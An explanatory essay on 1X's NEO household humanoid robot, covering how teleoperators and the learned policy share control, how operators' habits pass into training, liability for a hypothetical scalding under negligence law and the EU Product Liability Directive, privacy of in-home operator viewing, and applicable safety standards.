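Suppose NEO is putting away dishes. Its control program, called a policy, receives camera images and joint positions and produces the next short series of movements. The robot picks up a plate and opens the cupboard, but the policy cannot find a way past a stack of glasses. An operator takes over, moves the glasses and puts the plate behind them. The policy then continues with the next plate. Someone watching from the table would not see that control had passed to the operator and back.

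1X can store the camera images and the operator's actions at each moment. In training, engineers adjust the policy until it produces similar movements when it receives similar images. Operators at 1X have long provided training data as well as controlling robots. In 2023, 1X's *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior* described behaviours that the company's operations staff had taught a robot by themselves.

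The policy also learns the operators' bad habits. The Maniformer team trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 recordings, of which up to 80% showed the operator pausing and taking detours. The table compares the policies trained on the lowest and highest shares of such recordings.

| Training recordings | Path of the operator-controlled wrist | Path of the wrist under the policy | Time the policy took |
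|---|---|---|---|
| No detours | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 25.3 s |
| 80% with detours | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 32.6 s |

The policy kept about 90% of the extra distance but smoothed out more than half of the extra jerkiness. These percentages come from one task and one kind of policy, so they may not hold for NEO. The recordings in question all showed a successful transfer, so checking only whether the operator finished the job would not have caught the problem.

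A policy can also copy an action without the reason for it. In another experiment by the team, the robot had to reach for a block outside its view with the nearer hand. Some operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it. A policy trained on their recordings chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than chance. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, a policy trained on those recordings chose correctly in all 30 trials.

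### From an operator's habit to an accident

A hypothetical operator finds it hard to judge NEO's grip by eye. Before carrying a pan to the sink, she rests it half over the edge of the counter and grips it again, but only when she can hear that the children are in another room. The pan always reaches the sink, so 1X keeps the recordings.

If the policy learns from images and joint positions but not from sound, it may learn to rest pans on the edge without learning to listen first. After the next update, NEO would do this in hundreds of homes, and a child in one of them could pull the handle.

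The operator bears little responsibility. She took a precaution that worked, and may not have known that 1X would use her recordings to train other robots. 1X chose the recordings, decided what the policy could sense, tested it and sent out the update, so it should answer for the result. The operator would deserve more blame if she had broken an instruction about counter edges or hidden an earlier accident.

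Tracing the habit back to her would be difficult, because the policy mixes the effects of many recordings. Engineers could train a second version without her recordings and check whether it still rests pans on the edge, but only if 1X had kept the recordings and knew who made each one. If a family asks 1X to delete the video of its kitchen, 1X may also lose evidence of where the habit came from.

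### A dropped pan

Suppose NEO is carrying a pan of hot water when the pan falls and burns a four-year-old girl. According to Road to VR, Børnich has said that NEO can't pick up hot, heavy or sharp things. If this is a rule and not a physical limit, it works only if the operator or the software recognises that the pan is hot. A pan dropped from 0.9 m reaches the floor in 0.43 s, so the decisions that could prevent the burn have to be made before it falls.

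In an ordinary negligence claim, the girl's family has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the burn. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers another route by making a manufacturer liable, even without fault, when a defect in its product injures someone. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States only from 2027, so NEOs sold in the EU should come under the directive.

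**An operator is in control.** If the operator can see the girl and still swings the pan past her, he is careless, and 1X normally has to pay for the harm its employee carelessly causes at work. If his video has frozen or the blurring hides how close she is, he may not be careless, and the family would need to show that 1X gave him unsuitable equipment.

The directive is less certain to help when the mistake is purely human. It doesn't cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service. Expert mode seems to fit that description. A court would probably count the software that carries the picture and the commands as part of the product, but it might not count the operator's judgement.

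**When the software is acting alone,** no person makes a careless movement, so a negligence claim would have to show that 1X was careless in how it trained, tested or released the policy. A family would find that hard to prove. Under the directive, the family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. If a later update from 1X caused the defect, 1X could not escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

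**Control changed two seconds earlier.** Suppose the software detects that the pan is slipping and hands over to an operator. With a round-trip latency of 0.3 s and a reaction time of 1 s, his first command takes effect after 1.3 s, which leaves 0.7 s to save the pan. He also has to work out what the robot is holding and where the girl is. If 1X blamed him, he would be a moral crumple zone. Control could also pass back to the software, if an operator ends his session while NEO holds the pan in a grip the policy has never used.

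Both handovers are bad design. NEO should lower a slipping pan to the nearest surface by itself, and an operator should have to put a pan down before signing off. A court might find 1X negligent for not requiring this. Under the directive, the family could argue that the handover was the defect, without having to prove whose command opened the hand.

1X would hold most of the evidence. According to 钟, NEO's new hands measure pressure, sideways force and the tendency to slip, so a log could show whether the pan slid out of a closed hand or the hand opened. The log would also have to include the time of the handover, as in Tesla's robotaxi crashes. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal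 use. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

A company cannot disclose a log it never kept, so the rule on excessive difficulty is especially important for robots with poor records. A parent's carelessness in leaving the girl near the robot does not reduce her claim against 1X under the directive, though 1X may be able to recover part of the money from the parent.

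American buyers depend on state law and their contracts. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the company's liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows, and leave the warranty to terms of sale that customers see later. The girl has not agreed to any of these terms. In the EU, the directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability under it.

### Who can see inside the home

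Early buyers have to agree that 1X's staff can see into their homes through the robot, Ynetnews' *NEO* reports. Børnich says this is because 1X cannot improve the product without their data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that it does not sell the data or build profiles from it, and that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO. The two accounts are compatible if owners can refuse to let recordings be used for training but cannot rule out an operator looking in. Guests and children have not agreed to be seen by operators or decided whether recordings can be used for training.

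1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which customers accepted with their pre-orders, covers the website and orders but does not mention the robot's cameras or operators. Before the first delivery, 1X should tell owners how long it keeps video, who can watch it and whether deleting a recording also removes it from future training.

These worries have a precedent. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took intimate pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, in the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela who labeled the images shared some of them online. NEO also has hands, and TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who fears that police with a warrant could make an operator search a wallet while the owner is out. Police can already search a home with a warrant, but a robot could let them do so without going there.

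NEO's operators work in California, but the cost of their time gives 1X a reason to hire abroad. Workers in Manila already take over shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience stores when the robots make mistakes. Under data-protection law, letting a foreign contractor view video from a home in the EU would generally count as a transfer of personal data, which requires legal safeguards. Investigators could find an operator abroad hard to question, as with Waymo's agents in the Philippines, and 1X might argue that the contractor employing the operator is liable for the operator's carelessness. Families would be better protected if 1X accepted liability for every operator, regardless of location.

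### What safety standards require

The main international standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots. Manufacturers who follow it assess the risks, remove them by design where possible, add protective measures and warn users about any risks that remain. The hazards it lists include wrong decisions by an autonomous robot. The standard is voluntary, but following it can help a company show that its product meets EU law.

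Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot but makes a walking humanoid fall over, and NEO weighs more than most four-year-olds. ISO has a separate project, 25785-1, for robots that balance actively, but it covers industrial workplaces. A home humanoid needs a stop function that makes it kneel or sit before it switches off, even if the operator's connection has failed.

1X's product page for NEO lists a padded body, covered joints and a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure of how badly a blow could injure the head. The limit in US car crash tests is 570 for a dummy of a three-year-old. These features help protect a child if NEO bumps into them, but they don't reduce the danger from whatever it is carrying.

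The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to addressing the problem of evidence. It requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers to keep the data for a year. But the records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, not to settle a family's claim. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so a manufacturer could argue that it does not apply to a robot that washes dishes.
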